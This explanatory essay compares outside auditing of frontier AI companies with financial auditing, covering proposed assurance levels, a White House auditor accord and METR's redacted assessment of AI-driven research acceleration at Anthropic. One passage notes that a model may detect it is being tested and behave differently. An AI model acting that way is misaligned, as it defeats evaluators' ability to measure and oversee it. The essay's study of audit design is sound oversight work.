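AI companies publish a system card with most important new models. The card reports what the model can do, how the company tested it and which risks the company found. It serves roughly the same purpose as a wholesaler's financial statements. The company writes it, and readers cannot see what the company left out. In 2026, researchers, the US government and some AI companies tried to add an outside examiner.

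An AI company has all three advantages a firm can have over its overseers. It knows more about its models, it employs many of the few people who understand how to train them, and it keeps nearly all the records. Its models may also be better than the overseers at some of the tasks being tested, such as writing software.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside auditors to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security and to judge the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would get deep but secure access to information that the public cannot see. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best.

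The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of models, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, not just its products, because a model can do damage inside the company before its release.

Not every audit would justify the same confidence, so the plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
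|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's word | Something about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | More about the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
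| AAL-4 | Takes the fewest assumptions for granted | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. In a first-level audit, the auditor might repeat the test on a model the company supplies. In a second-level audit, the auditor might also read internal records and interview staff to find out whether other tests went worse. Only a fourth-level audit could rule out that the company had doctored the records or supplied a specially prepared model.

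Below AAL-4, an audit's result depends partly on the company's honesty, a weakness financial audits share. Anyone who designs an audit system has to either tell readers that it does not cover some kinds of deception or secure unusually deep access. The levels at least show which choice was made, which a clean opinion on a company's accounts does not.

An AI audit can also go out of date much faster than a financial audit. A company may change its model the week after an audit, whereas a balance sheet for 31 December remains a claim about that date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

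Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that examine AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. They also propose restraints on auditors, such as waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to hold auditors accountable.

An assurance level describes how much an auditor can see but does not measure how willing the auditor is to report it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) focused on that problem. It compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and cited cases in which companies compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them. It named five things an audit system has to settle: what the auditor examines, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor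 gets, which professional standards apply, and what happens after the audit.

### Six companies promise to hire an auditor

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The companies had signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new dates:

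| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| The end of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appointed an outside auditor, and published a plan with dates for technical controls |
| The end of January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This risk is important, but it is only part of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

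The commitments leave open most of the questions that Raji and colleagues raised. As Stan notes, they set no deadline for finishing the audit. They also do not cover who must approve the auditor, what the auditor may see or whether the results will be public. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm of its choice to examine one narrow subject. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might certify only that a company had followed its own rules.

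A deadline is still useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor. They will learn more from the companies' contracts with auditors, if the companies publish them.

### METR inside Anthropic

In the most ambitious examination so far, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It published the results on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

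Anthropic chose METR as its examiner and supplied offices and equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also kept the right to require redactions. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units by which AI companies measure the use of their models. METR used the tokens mostly to analyze data, so Anthropic's models presumably helped to examine Anthropic. An auditor in that position would be wise to repeat a sample of the analysis by hand or with another company's model.

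| | Audit of a US listed company | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The board's audit committee | Anthropic | The company |
| Who pays | The company | Nobody, apart from the free tokens | Presumably the company |
| Standard for the company's claims | US GAAP | Largely Anthropic's own policy | The company's own minimum standards |
| Who controls what the public reads | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must publish it | METR writes the report and Anthropic can redact it | Not settled |
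| Who inspects the auditor | The PCAOB | No comparable body | No comparable body |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial test, but the operational one is harder to meet when the company controls the building, the computers and the data. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs access to do its work may be as reluctant to lose it as an accounting firm is to lose a fee.

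METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but conflicts like this will recur because evaluators and AI companies want to hire the same people.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many AI tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of this speedup. On a simple reading, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one.

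The figure depends on choices that an accounting standard would settle in a financial audit. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out some of these caveats and reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Readers cannot check the calculation properly. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since details of how to train better models would be valuable to competitors, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

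Shareholders do not see an auditor's working papers either. METR's readers arguably learned more about the gaps, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The more serious difference from a financial audit is that nobody besides METR has a duty to read the full file, so readers have to rely on METR's account. PCAOB inspectors can open an accounting firm's papers and find that it never checked with the bank.

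Anthropic also dropped one planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could only report what had happened. By contrast, if the directors of a listed company stopped its auditor from examining inventory, the auditor could refuse to give a clean opinion, and the company would have trouble meeting its legal duty to file audited accounts.

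### The difference between 1.97 and 2

METR's access had already exposed a problem in Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that goes twice as fast as normal. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company said the acceleration was below that level. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under twice the normal rate. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible.

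METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was arithmetically correct for that indicator but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its own limit of 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The estimates were too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to show which side of the limit Anthropic was on.

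Despite the understatement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it calls it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. But only an examiner who had both versions of the report could have caught the difference in tone.

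An earlier review had found a plainer mistake in a February 2026 report by Anthropic, which argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to prove much anyway. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

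PCAOB inspectors also distinguish poor evidence from a wrong conclusion, but they do so when judging auditors. Here the examiner publicly applied the distinction to the company itself. However, the report also relied on private tests and monitoring, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the evaluators did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

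### A safety threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

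This was possible because the policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic stated that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

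The determination came five days after METR published its assessment. The assessment may have influenced the determination, but before it was published, Anthropic had already told investors that the threshold was close.

The statement carries more legal weight in a prospectus than it would in a risk report. Under US law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a materially misleading statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone intended to deceive. That rule does not cover a report on the company's website.

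The statement may go unchecked, however. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The accounting firm's opinion covers the financial statements, not a company's forecast of how fast its models will improve.

A statement of expectation is also hard to prove false, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. An investor who sued would have to show that such an omission mattered, and could recover only money lost on the shares. Someone harmed by an AI system could not sue under this law unless they were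 also a shareholder.

Investors may not regard faster AI research as bad news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the original filing, argues that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company plays down the danger. A mining company that reports a collapsed tunnel is warning its shareholders, but an AI company that reports much faster progress may be encouraging its shareholders while warning the public, so securities law gives it a weaker reason to be candid about the danger.

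### Records that only the company keeps

A financial auditor can check a company's claims with its bank and customers, who keep records for their own reasons. Few outside parties hold such records about AI companies. If a company claims that it removed dangerous biology papers from a model's training data, an auditor can read the company's list of files, but no outside party has a second copy to compare with it. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips the company rented without knowing how the company used them. The examination that Anthropic cancelled concerned how the company divided its computing power internally, which a supplier's invoices could not have shown.

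Double-entry bookkeeping gives financial auditors another advantage, because an invented sale also puts a false asset in the accounts, which the auditor can check. If an AI company runs ten safety tests and publishes only the best eight, the published results contain no discrepancy that would reveal the other two. An auditor would need the company's own log of tests to find them, and would have to trust that the log was complete.

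Outside examiners sometimes have to ask the company itself for information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company a list of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers increased the evaluators' confidence, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Financial auditors similarly require managers to sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor. These answers are useful because a direct lie puts the person who tells it at risk, but they cannot replace an independent record.

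AI companies could create better records in advance. If a company had to give an outsider a dated code computed from each test log, like the codes in a lenders' registry, it could not later rewrite the log without detection. This would work only for tests that the company had logged honestly.

### Tests that an examiner can repeat

AI auditors have one large advantage over financial auditors because they can give a model the same task thousands of times and change one detail at a time, while nobody can rerun Enron's year 2000 with a different chief financial officer. Such testing is closer than most financial auditing to the second readings that engineering colleges took at Gujarat's factories. A regulator could have another laboratory repeat the tests behind a random fifth of the results in every system card, so that a company that invented a result would risk being caught.

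The arithmetic of sampling also applies to tests of AI models. If a model fails in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. An auditor can automate that many runs and finish them quickly, but could hardly visit that many warehouses. Even so, a clean result still allows a failure rate of almost one in 1,000, at which a model handling 10 million similar requests a day could fail nearly 10,000 times daily.

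Test runs must also resemble real use, and the examiner must have the same model that customers use. A company could supply a more cautious version, as a wholesaler might move good stock into the one warehouse the auditor plans to inspect. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case repeating the same test adds little.

Customers and academics can test a company's released models without its permission, but not the models it keeps internal. This limitation affected estimates of Anthropic's rate of progress. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the underlying rate had not changed. Adding more internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

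An examiner can rerun a model to test whether it will help a hacker, but rerunning it will not show whether managers ignored a warning, whether a thief could copy the model, or how fast research is moving. To answer these questions about the company, AI auditors depend on documents and interviews. They face the same difficulties as an auditor at Enron, but have fewer outside records to rely on.

### The case against private auditors

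Skeptics can argue that a weak audit is worse than none, because it gives the company a certificate to show customers and politicians. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. They point out that the standards for auditing companies' social and environmental records are often so vague that an auditor can approve almost anything. They also describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it was 100% accurate under a method associated with the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address complaints about where the company got its pictures of people's faces.

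The same paper credits outsiders with many of the most important discoveries about harmful algorithms. For years, a US government testing program for facial recognition did not measure whether the systems worked equally well for different groups. The program began measuring this after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Much like the reporters who exposed Wirecard, the outsiders needed no contract with the companies, so nobody could redact their findings.

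But that example also weakens the case for relying on government examiners, since a government program had missed the problem. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to do the work. Outsiders who can test only public products would not have found the gap between the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

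A government can force a company to hand over documents, which METR cannot do. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment, but supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the full report and the evidence behind it. A subpoena would prevent Anthropic from deciding alone what its overseers may read. Members of Congress would still need experts to interpret the documents, and trade secrets might leak.

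The skeptics are most convincing about audits that a company commissions under its own rules and can cut short. They are less convincing if they mean that private examiners contribute nothing, because METR found a miscounted survey answer and a misleading public estimate that no regulator had reported. METR's work would be more reliable if someone other than the company could choose the examiner, guarantee access and read the redacted pages.

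Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Few organizations have the necessary experience. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A regulator that wanted to assign auditors at random would therefore have few to choose from, and most of them would already know the companies well.
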